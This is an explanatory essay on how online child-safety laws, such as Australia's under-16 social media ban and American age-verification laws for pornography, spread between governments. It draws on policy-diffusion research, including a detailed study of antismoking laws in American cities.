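# How online child-safety laws spread between countries and what that implies for AI rules

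## How policies spread between governments

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media services. Other governments took up the idea quickly. Among members and candidate members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, the number considering an age limit for social media rose from one at the end of 2023 to 12 two years later and 25 by April 2026, according to the OECD's *The push for social media age restrictions is spreading fast* (2026). *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) counts more than 60 countries worldwide that were formally exploring restrictions by October 2026.

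Most of the governments exploring a restriction, however, have not passed a law. Perrino counted only eleven countries that had passed or implemented a national restriction, and only seven that had put a ban into practice. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa had come out against a full ban. The OECD found that nearly all the proposals set an age of 15 or 16, and judged that Australia's choice of 16 "appears to have anchored the debate". It is unclear why so many governments moved at once and towards nearly the same age.

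For decades, political scientists have studied policy diffusion, the influence of one government's policy choices on another's. They have mostly looked at areas such as taxes, pensions and treaties. Their findings are also relevant to AI, because governments now writing AI rules have to decide whether to copy the first movers, wait for their results or design their own rules.

### The laws in question

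Governments that want to protect children online choose mainly between two kinds of law. An age-limit law, such as Australia's, bars people under a set age from holding accounts on listed services. A safety-by-design duty lets children stay on a service but requires the company to make its features safe for them. The Regulatory Review's *Access Bans and Safety by Design* (2026) gives Nebraska and California as examples of this second approach. Perrino concludes that governments generally prefer design duties to full bans. This makes it harder to count the countries that followed Australia, because some may have responded to its law by adopting a design duty instead of copying the ban.

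Either kind of law may call for age assurance, meaning any method of establishing how old a user is. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into four approaches. Age verification relies on official documents, or on a body such as a bank that has already checked them. Age estimation uses a person's face, voice or movement, and age inference draws on a user's online behaviour. The fourth approach leaves the decision to a parent. These tools are weak around an age limit of 16. Many people under 16 have no identity document, and when the American standards institute NIST tested facial estimation in 2024, even the best algorithms missed teenagers' ages by around three to five years on average. Two countries can therefore set the same age limit and end up with very different rules in practice, depending on which checks they accept.

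### Diffusion, convergence and coincidence

The standard definition of policy diffusion comes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on how free markets and democracy spread in the late twentieth century. Diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries", sometimes with an international organisation or a private body in between. In an older version, by the sociologist David Strang, diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a policy raises or lowers the chance that another will adopt it. It therefore includes a minister dropping her own bill after watching a similar scheme fail abroad. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, notes that governments can also influence one another in abandoning policies they already have.

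Convergence means that policies become more alike, whether or not any government influenced another. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, insists on separating diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is an outcome. Simmons and colleagues measured convergence by dividing the standard deviation of countries' scores by their average. For privatisation, open capital markets and democracy, this ratio fell markedly during the 1980s and 1990s, but the fall does not show who influenced whom. The S-shaped curve that scholars associate with diffusion, in which a few countries adopt a policy, then many, and then the curve flattens, has much the same limitation. Governments that reached the same conclusion separately, a few early, most in the middle and some late, would produce a similar curve.

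Governments facing the same problem may arrive at the same answer independently, so anyone who claims that a policy spread between them has to show that diffusion is the better explanation. In an early draft of *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2004) compared independent adoption to a rain squall, when people in the street put up their umbrellas within seconds of each other without imitating anyone. The statistician Francis Galton raised a similar difficulty in 1889, when he commented on a paper that compared the marriage laws of many peoples. He asked how far the customs were independent, since some tribes might have drawn theirs from a common source and be "duplicate copies of the same original". Social scientists still call this Galton's problem.

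It is plausible that countries adopted age limits in response to the same conditions rather than by copying one another. Flew, in *To age-gate or not to age-gate?* (2026), identifies four causes shared by many countries: more negative views of social media since about 2016, the dominance of a handful of companies, a loss of faith in self-regulation, and a shift of internet policy from expert circles into electoral politics. Support for age limits has run at 60 to 80 per cent in Australia and about 75 per cent in British polls. Governments may also have taken the idea from a common source. Jonathan Haidt, a professor at New York University, proposed an under-16 ban in his 2024 bestseller *The Anxious Generation*. If two governments both took the idea from Haidt, it would look as if one had copied the other.

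Shared causes explain the timing less well. Most of Flew's factors had been building for a decade, yet the OECD's count doubled in the four months after the Australian law took effect. The political scientists Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward made a similar argument about democracy, that income and education change too slowly to easily explain democratic transitions that cluster in one region. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a burst of news coverage could push a government to announce that it is "considering" a law it was already moving towards. In that case, Australia would have affected the timing of the announcement and little else.

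### Learning, emulation, competition and coercion

If one government's policies do influence another's, they can do so in four ways, according to Simmons and colleagues. Most later research starts from their list, sometimes to dispute it.

Learning means that a government adopts or rejects a policy because of its results elsewhere. In the textbook Bayesian version, an official starts with a belief about whether a policy works and revises it according to how much more likely the evidence from abroad would be if the policy works than if it does not. For example, a hypothetical minister gives a scheme a 30 per cent chance of working, then reads an evaluation whose findings are twice as likely if the scheme works as if it does not. Her odds move from 3:7 to 6:7, so her confidence should rise to about 46 per cent. Gilardi cites Craig Volden's study of health insurance for poor children in the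 American states, which found that states were more likely to imitate programmes that had raised the share of children with insurance while keeping costs low.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone learns the truth. Officials have little time, so they look at famous successes and neglect the rest, and their politics affect how they interpret the evidence. In a study of public employment cuts in OECD countries, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that governments responded to signs that cuts had helped an economy but heavily discounted signs that a larger public sector was good for growth. Simmons and colleagues also relay a warning from economists that if each actor draws its lesson from the decisions of a few leaders and disregards what it knows itself, the group can behave like a herd. Ten adoptions may then provide hardly more evidence than the first.

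A policy's "results" can include success in reaching its goals, in putting it into operation, and in winning political support. Gilardi separates these three, and a government may care mostly about the last. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, give the example of burqa bans in Switzerland. The canton of Ticino, where almost all the women who wore burqas were rich tourists from the Middle East, put a ban to a popular vote, and 65.4 per cent approved it. Politicians in other cantons soon proposed similar laws, and campaigners launched a nationwide initiative. The vote had shown these politicians that the ban was popular, whatever they thought of its merits. The distinction matters a great deal for age-limit laws, because a government can poll voters in a week but needs years to gather evidence about children's welfare.

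In emulation, a government adopts a policy without needing evidence that it works, because respected or similar governments have it and having it has become part of what a proper government does. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries, because the poorer signatories lacked the means to carry the treaties out. Simmons and colleagues interpret this as evidence that international norms influence governments, and not necessarily as evidence of bad faith. Gilardi describes emulation as a shift in the burden of proof from advocates, who have to make the case for a policy while it is new, to opponents, who have to explain why their country should be the exception once it is common.

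Policies spread through competition when a government sets its policy in response to other governments that want the same investment, firms or customers. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons studied bilateral investment treaties, in which a country promises foreign investors legal protection. They found that developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their closest competitors for trade and investment had done so. The rivalry does not have to be real. Swiss cantons cut or abolished their taxes on bequests from the 1980s onwards, and the most common argument in their parliaments was that wealthy old people would otherwise move to a canton with lower taxes. Marius Brülhart and Raphaël Parchet later studied where such people moved and found no response to the tax. Gilardi and Wasserfallen describe the cantons' competition as self-induced.

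Competition between governments can raise standards as well as lower them. Gilardi calls the evidence "overwhelmingly against uniform downward convergence". The best-known example of standards rising is the California effect, which the political scientist David Vogel described in the 1990s. California set strict emission standards for cars, carmakers met them because they did not want to lose so large a market, and the federal government later adopted stricter rules of its own. Whether competition raises or lowers a standard depends largely on what the regulated firms would lose by leaving.

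The last mechanism is coercion, in which a more powerful government or body makes a policy choice damaging or impossible for another. The usual example is the International Monetary Fund, which attaches conditions to its loans. Simmons and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard of proof, which requires identifying the coercer, showing that it favoured the policy, and tracing how its pressure reached a government that depended on it. Even then, what looks like coercion may not be, since some governments seem to welcome the Fund's conditions as cover for reforms they already wanted. Pressure can also block a policy by making a law too damaging for a government that would like to pass it.

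Some scholars, including Gilardi and Wasserfallen, exclude coercion from the list, arguing that a government that merely carries out a demand is not responding to anyone else's policy choice. The argument has some merit as a matter of definition, but excluding coercion would leave out too much of how internet laws spread. Flew notes that American technology companies and the Trump administration oppose more ambitious plans to regulate platforms, which they regard as unfair to American firms. A researcher who ignored this pressure would mistake a government's retreat for a change of mind.

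### The Brussels Effect

The Brussels Effect is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the European Union's capacity to set rules for people far outside it. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide because a single standard is simpler than several, and de jure when other states pass similar laws. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law. Global companies overhauled how they handled European users' data to comply with it, and often extended the same protections to customers elsewhere.

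Strictly speaking, only the de jure form is policy diffusion, because in the de facto form no second government has decided anything. Each form can encourage the other. For example, a company that already follows the EU rule in its home country has less reason to fight a national copy of it. The de jure form describes an outcome, so it still needs a mechanism to explain it. A parliament might copy an EU rule because the rule worked, because European law carries prestige, or because the country's exporters need access to the European market.

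In *Is There a ‘Canberra Effect’ From the Social Media Ban?* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), Abbey Cubit and Sébastien Fassiaux argue that a smaller country can do the same to some extent. They credit Australia with prompting legislative initiatives across Europe, which would be a de jure effect. They expect a weaker de facto effect, because Australia is a much smaller market and global companies can easily separate their Australian operations from the rest. For example, a platform that removes 15-year-olds in Australia has no technical reason to remove them in Canada.

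### Why the mechanisms are hard to tell apart

On paper the four mechanisms are distinct. In published research they blur badly. Martino Maggetti and Gilardi went through more than 100 diffusion studies and recorded which observable fact each study had used as its sign of learning, emulation or competition. Gilardi reproduces the counts:

| Indicator | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
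| Geographic proximity | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Joint membership of organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Success of the policy | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Similar position in a network | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Number of previous adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Geographic proximity is the clearest problem. Researchers took it ten times as a sign that governments had learned from their neighbours and eleven times as a sign that they had emulated them. New Zealand, for example, is Australia's neighbour and close trading partner, with similar language and institutions. If it passed an age limit, the reason could be conversations between officials, a wish to match a peer, or worries about a shared market. The two countries could also have acted independently, since neighbours tend to have similar problems. The success of the policy is the only indicator that distinguishes fairly well between these explanations.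 Researchers took it as a sign of learning in 18 of its 21 uses, but data on success arrive last.

Better measurement would help separate the mechanisms, but they also overlap in practice. Simmons and colleagues concede that a government may follow the International Monetary Fund's advice because it needs the loan, because it has come to share the Fund's ideas, or for both reasons. There is also no sharp line between learning from a few admired countries and emulating them. Several mechanisms can operate at once. The study of investment treaties found strong signs of competition and weaker signs of learning, could not rule out coercion, and found no emulation through region, language or colonial history.

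In *Theorizing policy diffusion* (2022), Joachim Blatter, Lea Portmann and Frowin Rausis argue that scholars compiled the four mechanisms from earlier findings without a common principle, so each label covers several ideas. "Learning" includes both a lone official who updates her beliefs and a community of experts that builds shared knowledge. "Competition" combines a stimulus, harm from a neighbour's policy, with one possible response, although the affected government may prefer to negotiate a joint standard. "Emulation" covers whatever the other mechanisms leave out. The set is also unbalanced, because in its usual form three of the four mechanisms assume that governments are calculating and three assume that they are equals.

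Their replacement starts from two distinctions. The first is whether governments pursue interests and legal entitlements or respond to shared beliefs and reputations. The second is whether the parties (or the competing policies) are on an equal footing. Combining these distinctions gives four types, each with two pathways, one within a single policy field and one across fields.

Interest-driven diffusion takes place between formal equals, when agencies exchange information about a common problem or when a policy abroad has effects across the border that force a response. Rights-driven diffusion requires a legal hierarchy, in which a higher court rules against a government's policy or an organisation requires a change of policy as a condition of membership. In ideology-driven diffusion, international families of parties or coalitions of advocates spread a policy between countries because it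 fits their beliefs. Recognition-driven diffusion depends on reputation. A government that wants to look responsible adopts what experts have rated best practice, while one that wants to look responsive to sudden public worry adopts a ready-made solution from people who can point to a country that already has it.

That last pathway fits the politics of children and social media well, whereas the older scheme would have to split it between emulation and learning from political success. But Blatter and colleagues built their typology for liberal democracies and say it would need adapting for autocracies, and Perrino's list includes China, Vietnam, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. They also tie inequality between governments to law, which leaves no obvious place for a powerful state that threatens a weaker one outside any legal framework. Gilardi blames the same confusion on measurement and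 calls most new conceptual distinctions "hairsplitting". The four familiar labels remain more practical for a mixed set of countries, as long as a case can have more than one label.

### Five questions for each case

Statistical tests of diffusion need a fair number of adoptions, and eleven countries with differing laws are too few. These tests also tend to leave out policies that never spread, as Gilardi and Wasserfallen warn, so they miss governments that considered a policy and rejected it. Studying individual decisions closely can work better if researchers ask the same questions about every government, including those that rejected the policy.

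1. Who acted first? Influence runs forward in time, so the dates of announcements, bills and votes matter more than the date on which a law took effect. A government that had already drafted its law before another country moved cannot have got the idea there, though it may have borrowed details or courage.

2. What did the follower know of the results when it decided? Practical learning requires results to learn from. In April 2026 the OECD still thought it too early to draw meaningful conclusions about how the existing age limits were performing. A government that committed itself before then may have learned that such a law is popular, or may have been emulating, but it can hardly have learned that the law protects children.

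3. What text or design do the two laws share? Borrowed wording is strong evidence; historians can show, for example, that Portugal's constitution of 1822 drew heavily on the Spanish one of 1812. A shared label is weak evidence. Ghana adopted inflation targeting in 2009, as respected central banks had done, but with a target of 7 to 9 per cent where rich countries aimed at about 2, and prices rose by more than 19 per cent that year. The political scientist Kurt Weyland separates a principle, which gives only a general direction, from a model, which comes with a worked-out design. "Protect children online" is a principle. An age of 16, a list of services and a fine for companies make up a model.

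4. What pressure did outsiders apply? Threats from a stronger government, or conditions on trade and membership, point to coercion. A minister's fear that firms will leave for a rival with looser rules points to competition, even if the fear is mistaken. Lobbying by companies belongs under this question too, especially where a bill stalls.

5. Would the follower have acted anyway? This is the rain-squall explanation again, and usually the hardest to exclude. Earlier domestic bills, long-standing campaigns and high poll numbers all make independent action more likely. Speeches and official papers that cite the foreign law count the other way, but only somewhat, since politicians like to quote a precedent for what they had already decided to do. The most useful comparison is with a similar country that had the same worries and the same foreign example in front of it, and chose differently.

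## Antismoking laws in American cities, a measured case

Eleven national age limits are too few for a statistical test, but American cities passed hundreds of antismoking laws between 1975 and 2000. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tracks three kinds of law over those years in all 675 cities with at least 50,000 residents: restrictions on smoking in government buildings, restrictions on smoking in restaurants, and rules that made it harder for young people to get cigarettes, such as fines for shops that sold to minors.

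Almost any mechanism could lead a city to follow its neighbours, so Shipan and Volden built separate measures for learning, competition, coercion and emulation (which they call "imitation").

### How the study measured each mechanism

For each city, year and kind of law, the researchers recorded whether the city passed its first law of that kind that year. Once it had, they dropped it from the data for that kind of law. This left more than 32,000 observations. On average, a city without a given kind of law had a 1.5 per cent chance of passing one in any year.

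The researchers measured learning by the share of a state's population that already lived under a local law of the same kind. The larger this share, the more experience officials elsewhere in the state could draw on. They measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city in the same state already had the law. For Oakland, that city is San Francisco. They reasoned that smaller cities want to look like the leading ones.

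The competition measure is based on the fear that smokers will eat and shop in the next town. For each city, the researchers divided the total population of all cities within 10 miles that lacked the law by the city's own population. If a town is next to a city five times its size and neither restricts smoking in restaurants, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2. The higher score means that the town has far more to lose by acting alone.

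To measure coercion, they recorded whether each state had its own law on the subject and whether it had forbidden its cities to pass their own. Such a ban is a form of preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or forbids rules made at a lower level.

Cities might also have acted at the same time for the same reasons. Shipan and Volden allowed for this by controlling for each city's size, income, education and form of government, and for the state's smoking rate, tobacco farming and lobbyists. They also controlled for the calendar year, to account for changes that affected the whole country at once. These controls would not fully account for a change of opinion within one state. If Californians, for example, had turned against smoking faster than everyone else, Californian cities would have acted in quick succession, and some of that would have looked like learning in the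 results.

### Testing the mechanisms separately and together

When Shipan and Volden tested the mechanisms one at a time, all four seemed to matter. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of the state's population covered was associated with 49 per cent higher odds of adoption, and preemption with 94 per cent lower odds. A city was about three times as likely to adopt a law once its nearest bigger neighbour had done so. Cities also competed defensively, holding back when many people nearby lived without the law, but the researchers found no sign that they stayed lax to attract smokers from stricter neighbours.

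They then put all the mechanisms into one model, so each estimate accounted for the others. The table converts the model's coefficients into changes in the yearly odds of adoption.

| Circumstance | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more percentage points of the state's population covered (learning) | 49% higher | 38% higher |
| Nearest bigger city has the law (imitation) | about 3 times | 58% higher |
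| Competition measure one standard deviation higher | 33% lower | 26% lower |
| State has its own law (coercion) | 26% lower | 29% lower |
| State forbids local laws (coercion) | 94% lower | 94% lower |

The coefficient for imitation changed most, falling by more than half to 0.456, mainly because the model now included learning. The two measures overlap because when San Francisco passes a law, Oakland's nearest bigger city has acted and the share of Californians covered has also risen. A researcher who tested imitation alone would have credited it with a good deal of influence that belonged to the wider spread of laws through the state. Anyone who attributes the spread of age limits to Australia's example without measuring the alternatives risks the same mistake.

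The coefficients are easier to judge as probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a yearly adoption rate of 1.5 per cent means odds of 0.015 / 0.985, or about 0.0152. Each coefficient multiplies the odds by its exponential. For a city whose nearest bigger neighbour has the law, the multiplier is exp(0.456), or about 1.58, which raises the odds to 0.024 and the probability to about 2.3 per cent. For a city under preemption, the multiplier is exp(−2.75), or about 0.064, and the probability drops to about 0.1 per cent.

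If these yearly rates stayed constant for ten years, the average city would have a 14 per cent chance of passing the law, the city with the bigger neighbour a 21 per cent chance, and the city under preemption a 1 per cent chance. These figures are only illustrative, because the 1.5 per cent average already includes some cities whose neighbours had acted and some under preemption.

### Preemption

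Preemption had by far the largest effect in the study, by stopping cities from adopting antismoking laws. This is partly true by definition, because a city that may not legislate has little reason to try. The 94 per cent is best read as a measure of how completely preemption blocked adoption, which it did equally well in large and small cities.

The tobacco industry sought these state laws to win in state legislatures the fights it was losing in city councils. North Carolina's experience suggests what such laws prevented. When the state passed its preemption law, it gave local governments three months to adopt rules of their own that they could keep. They adopted 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. Some probably acted only because they were about to lose the chance, but the rush is hard to explain without local interest.

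A state law without preemption is a more doubtful example of coercion, though Shipan and Volden count it as one. Such a law lowered the odds of a city law by a little over a quarter, but a city whose residents are already protected by a state law may see no need for its own.

Cities also influenced states. Gilardi describes an earlier study of antismoking laws by the same two researchers, which found that local laws could either encourage a state to act or reduce the pressure on it to do so. Local laws mostly encouraged action where the state legislature was more professional, and mostly reduced the pressure where it had fewer resources.

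### Small cities and slow learners

A city that copies a leader in order to resemble it should do so quickly or lose interest. Evidence about results and the fear of losing customers should influence cities for longer. To test this, Shipan and Volden replaced each measure with its value two years earlier. The imitation coefficient fell by nearly half, to 0.243, and was barely distinguishable from zero. The estimated effects of learning and competition each fell by less than a quarter.

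This suggests that imitation mostly fades within about two years, and gives some reassurance that the measures capture different things. The timing is approximate, because the fall in the imitation coefficient is only slightly larger than the standard error (the usual measure of statistical uncertainty) of either estimate.

Small cities were more likely than large ones to imitate a bigger neighbour, and they learned less from other cities' experience. Once the nearest bigger city had a law, the odds of adoption were 59 per cent higher for a city of 50,000 people but 34 per cent higher for one of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Each additional 1 per cent of the state's population covered by local laws raised the odds by 3.2 per cent in the smaller city and 4.7 per cent in the larger. Shipan and Volden attribute this to large cities having bigger and more professional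 governments, which are better able to build on other cities' experiments. Small cities also worried more about losing business to their neighbours, a concern that disappeared at a population of around 150,000.

City size is probably a proxy for administrative capacity here, and a small country can have a very capable civil service. Small countries therefore won't necessarily copy laws while large ones wait for evidence.

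### Did the cities really learn?

The finding about learning needs the most caution. Shipan and Volden had no record of which results officials had seen. They measured the opportunity to learn, meaning how much experience officials could consult within their state. That measure would also rise if councils were merely joining a trend. In the counts of indicators that Gilardi reproduces, researchers treated the number of previous adopters as a sign of emulation more often than as a sign of learning.

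The two researchers defend their measure by arguing that the laws worked. Cities rarely repealed them, and studies found that antismoking policies could reduce smoking without hurting restaurants' business. The researchers concede that it would be harder to tell what cities had learned from one another if the evidence of success had been limited.

The studies cited as examples, however, appeared in 1999 and 2004, so a council that voted in 1985 could not have read them. It could have known that other cities had passed such laws and kept them, but that is mostly evidence about politics. The opportunity to learn is an even weaker measure for age-limit laws, which still lacked clear results when the OECD reviewed them.

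A more direct test has to measure results, as Shipan and Volden (2014) did for state rather than city tobacco laws in *When the smoke clears*. They found that states were more likely to copy youth smoking laws from states that had managed to limit youth smoking. This tendency was stronger where legislatures were more professional or where local governments had already experimented with such laws.

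Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, had already found a similar pattern in the Children's Health Insurance Program, which covers children from poorer families. He compared every pair of states for each year from 1998 to 2001 to see whether one had moved its programme closer to the other's on features such as eligibility, benefits and waiting periods. Evidence of success influenced states more when a change would save money than when it would cost money, and it influenced legislatures more than administrative agencies.

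Even this design records only that two states became more similar, so researchers have to infer influence from patterns across many pairs, as Gilardi and Füglister (2008) point out in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*. Boehmke (2009) warned in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* that the method can mistake convergence for emulation. Researchers can partly correct for this by leaving out pairs in which the supposed leader had no policy for the other to copy.

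Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, adopted that remedy and applied the method to 18 OECD countries that had considered cutting unemployment benefits. He asked whether a government was more likely to cut benefits after another country had done so, and measured how unemployment and the governing party's share of the vote had changed in the country that went first. Across all governments, neither outcome made a clear difference, which on its own would suggest that governments do not learn.

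The results differed when Gilardi separated governments by party. Right-wing governments were about 4 percentage points more likely to copy a cut if the governing party abroad had done well at the polls. Left-wing governments were about 7 points more likely to copy one if unemployment abroad had fallen. Gilardi suggests that the right already tended to believe in cuts and mainly wanted to know whether it could survive them, while the left doubted that cuts would help and needed evidence. The right's worry was reasonable, since in a 1996 survey of 13 countries, an average of only 22.5 per cent of people wanted their government to spend less on the unemployed.

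The electoral finding is more robust than the unemployment finding. When Gilardi counted only cuts of more than 0.75 percentage points in the share of lost wages that benefits replace, the difference between the parties' responses to election results remained statistically significant, but the difference between their responses to unemployment did not. Good evidence from Australia could therefore persuade one government but not another, depending on what each already believed and which results it cared about.

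### From cities to countries

The antismoking study ends in 2000, and American policies have since spread differently. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) examined 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. After that, the best predictor by far was whether states with similar party control had done so.

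When states adopt policies along party lines, their residents can miss out. Republican states tended to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, late or not at all, although the federal government paid nearly the whole bill and a larger share of their residents stood to benefit than in other states. DellaVigna and Kim caution that their results describe patterns and do not prove causes. Still, researchers may learn less from proximity and city size about a law passed in 2026 than about one passed in 1986.

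The political scientist Mallinson studied 83 policies that at least 42 American states eventually adopted and showed that key results changed with the period a researcher chose to observe. Age-limit laws are still spreading, so an estimate made at the end of 2026 of what drives them could look different in a few years, even if nobody has made a mistake.

Some of the measures would not transfer to countries at all. The competition measure depends on how far people will drive to a restaurant, and online services have no equivalent distance. The imitation measure assumes that smaller places copy larger ones, but Australia has fewer people than many of the countries now considering its law. Coercion differs most, because American cities are legally subordinate to their states, and a state can end local lawmaking with a single statute. Most countries have no government above them with that power.

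## The British design code and age checks for pornography

Governments were already borrowing one another's child-safety laws before Australia set its age limit. In 2022, California passed a law on the design of online services that closely followed a British code. Since then, more than two dozen American states have followed Louisiana in requiring pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults. American courts blocked parts of California's law but upheld the age checks, which shows how much a borrowed law depends on the legal system it enters.

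### What the British code requires

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which took effect in September 2020, sets 15 standards for how online services use children's data. Parliament asked for the code in the law that put the EU's General Data Protection Regulation into effect in Britain. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, wrote it.

The code applies to services that people under 18 are likely to use. As Lueks and colleagues explain, a company must either treat every user as a child or reliably distinguish children from adults and adjust its features and use of data accordingly. For example, a video app popular with teenagers could apply strict privacy settings to everyone, or check ages and apply them only to minors. The code is therefore a safety-by-design duty, although it rests on privacy law. It sets no minimum age for holding an account.

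### How the code reached California

The code's main architect was Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords who chairs the 5Rights Foundation, a British charity for children's digital rights. In late 2021 she approached Buffy Wicks, a Democratic member of California's Assembly, according to a Politico article quoted in a critical DC Journal opinion piece. Wicks introduced a bill with a Republican colleague, Jordan Cunningham, and 5Rights sponsored it, according to the charity's *Bipartisan Bill based on UK privacy law*. Wicks told Politico that they had "borrowed this from another country."

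Both laws cover services "likely to be accessed" by under-18s, and both call for high privacy settings by default and some way of establishing users' ages. *Age Appropriate Design Codes* (2022), a side-by-side comparison by the law firm Fieldfisher, describes the Californian law as very closely mirroring the British one. In Weyland's terms, California took a model and not just a principle. Legislators knew the model was British because the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2022) summarised the British code for them before they voted. California set its own enforcement rules, which let the state's attorney general seek up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

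California had little time to learn from British results. In May 2022, Kidron and Jonathan Haidt, who later proposed an under-16 ban, promoted the bill in Fortune (2022). By their account, the British code had then been law for only six months. The code's supporters could point to companies that had changed their products in response. This was evidence that companies would comply, but it came mostly from the code's advocates and did not show that children were better off. The legislature passed the bill unanimously, and the governor signed it on 15 September 2022.

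### What American courts did to California's law

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal district judge blocked the whole law in 2023. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted most of that order but kept the block on one central requirement, that companies assess and reduce the risk of their services exposing children to harmful material. The district judge then blocked the entire law again, and the state filed another appeal.

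In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit again lifted most of the order. NetChoice had challenged the law as a whole rather than its effect on a particular company. To win such a case, a challenger has to work out the full range of situations the law covers, and NetChoice had not done so. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the duty to estimate ages might be unconstitutional in some cases. The judges continued to block two other sets of rules, one limiting how companies could use children's data and the other banning "dark patterns", or manipulative design, because the wording did not make clear what the rules prohibited.

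The duties to estimate ages, set high privacy defaults and give age-appropriate notices could take effect from 2 April 2026, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cautioned that NetChoice might seek a third order and that California had agreed to delay enforcement when NetChoice sought one before.

The firm also pointed out that other states' design codes contain the same terms that the court found too vague. A state that copies a law can therefore copy its legal defects. But later drafters can also avoid those defects by studying what survived. Fox Johnson (2026) takes this more hopeful view in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, though she had filed a brief supporting California's law.

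### Louisiana's law and its copies

Louisiana was the first American state to require age checks for online pornography. Laurie Schlegel, a Republican state representative, sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2022 with little debate and one vote against, according to The Center Square's *Age Verification Law Could Face Legal Challenge*. Governor John Bel Edwards, a Democrat, signed it.

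Since January 2023, the law has applied to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is "harmful to minors", a legal category that covers most pornography. These sites must verify that each visitor is at least 18. They can accept a digital identity card, a government document or "transactional data", such as mortgage or employment records. They must not keep the identifying information afterwards. Parents can sue a site that fails to check.

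The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 9:2800.29* (2022) sets the threshold at "thirty-three and one-third percent of total material on a website", which is hard to apply. MultiState's *Supreme Court Ruling Could Impact State Age Verification Laws* points out that such laws generally don't specify whether to count images, minutes of video or file sizes, and that a site could avoid the law by adding harmless material. A large social network could also carry a great deal of pornography and stay well below a third.

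Other states copied the threshold anyway. Burgess (2023), an analyst at the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the trade body for companies that sell age checks, compared Louisiana's text with the laws that six other states had passed by June 2023. All six kept the one-third rule, and Mississippi's main clause matched Louisiana's word for word. Five of the six repeated an unusual definition of transactional data as "a sequence of information that documents an exchange, agreement, or transfer". Arkansas appears to have kept this definition even though it had replaced the method that used it with a federal identity standard. This suggests copying, because a legislature writing its own law would be unlikely to define a term it did not need.

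At least 27 states had passed such a law by September 2026, according to AVPA's *State laws for adult content* (2026). Many of them kept Louisiana's basic scheme and changed particular parts:

| State | A notable difference from Louisiana's original law |
|---|---|
| Virginia | Its own definition of harmful material, and checks against commercial databases |
| Arkansas | A federal identity standard for commercial checks |
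| Texas | Enforcement by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day |
| Kansas | A threshold of 25 per cent |
| Alabama | A compulsory health warning on pornographic sites |
| Tennessee | Criminal liability, with violations a felony |
| Florida | At least one anonymous method of proving age |

The first six states to follow Louisiana acted when its law had been in force for less than six months, too soon to have learned much about its effects on children. They could see that the law had political support, since it had passed almost unanimously. It is less clear who spread the text between states. The conservative Christian group Focus on the Family kept a list of such laws, Daily Citizen's *Pornography Age Verification Laws*, but the list doesn't show that the group drafted or promoted any particular bill. Legislators can also copy a published law without help.

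### The Supreme Court upholds age checks

Pornography companies and their trade association sued Texas over its version. A district judge blocked the law under strict scrutiny, the test American courts normally apply when a law restricts speech because of its content. The test requires a state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim, and the judge thought encouraging parents to install filtering software would restrict adults less. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, reversed that decision in 2024.

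Texas won 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The majority reasoned that states may already keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so, as it is in shops. It therefore considered any burden on adults incidental and applied a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny. A law passes this test if it serves an important aim and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Under this test, Texas did not have to prove that filters would work less well.

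The free-speech organisation FIRE argues in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the decision broke with earlier rulings on similar federal laws. The majority said those laws had kept the material from adults as well as children, while Texas only required adults to prove their age.

The Supreme Court's ruling came too late to explain most of the copying. In its decision, the court counted at least 21 other states with similar laws, so at least 22 of the 27 states had acted before they knew it would approve. The Fifth Circuit's decision may have reassured some of them.

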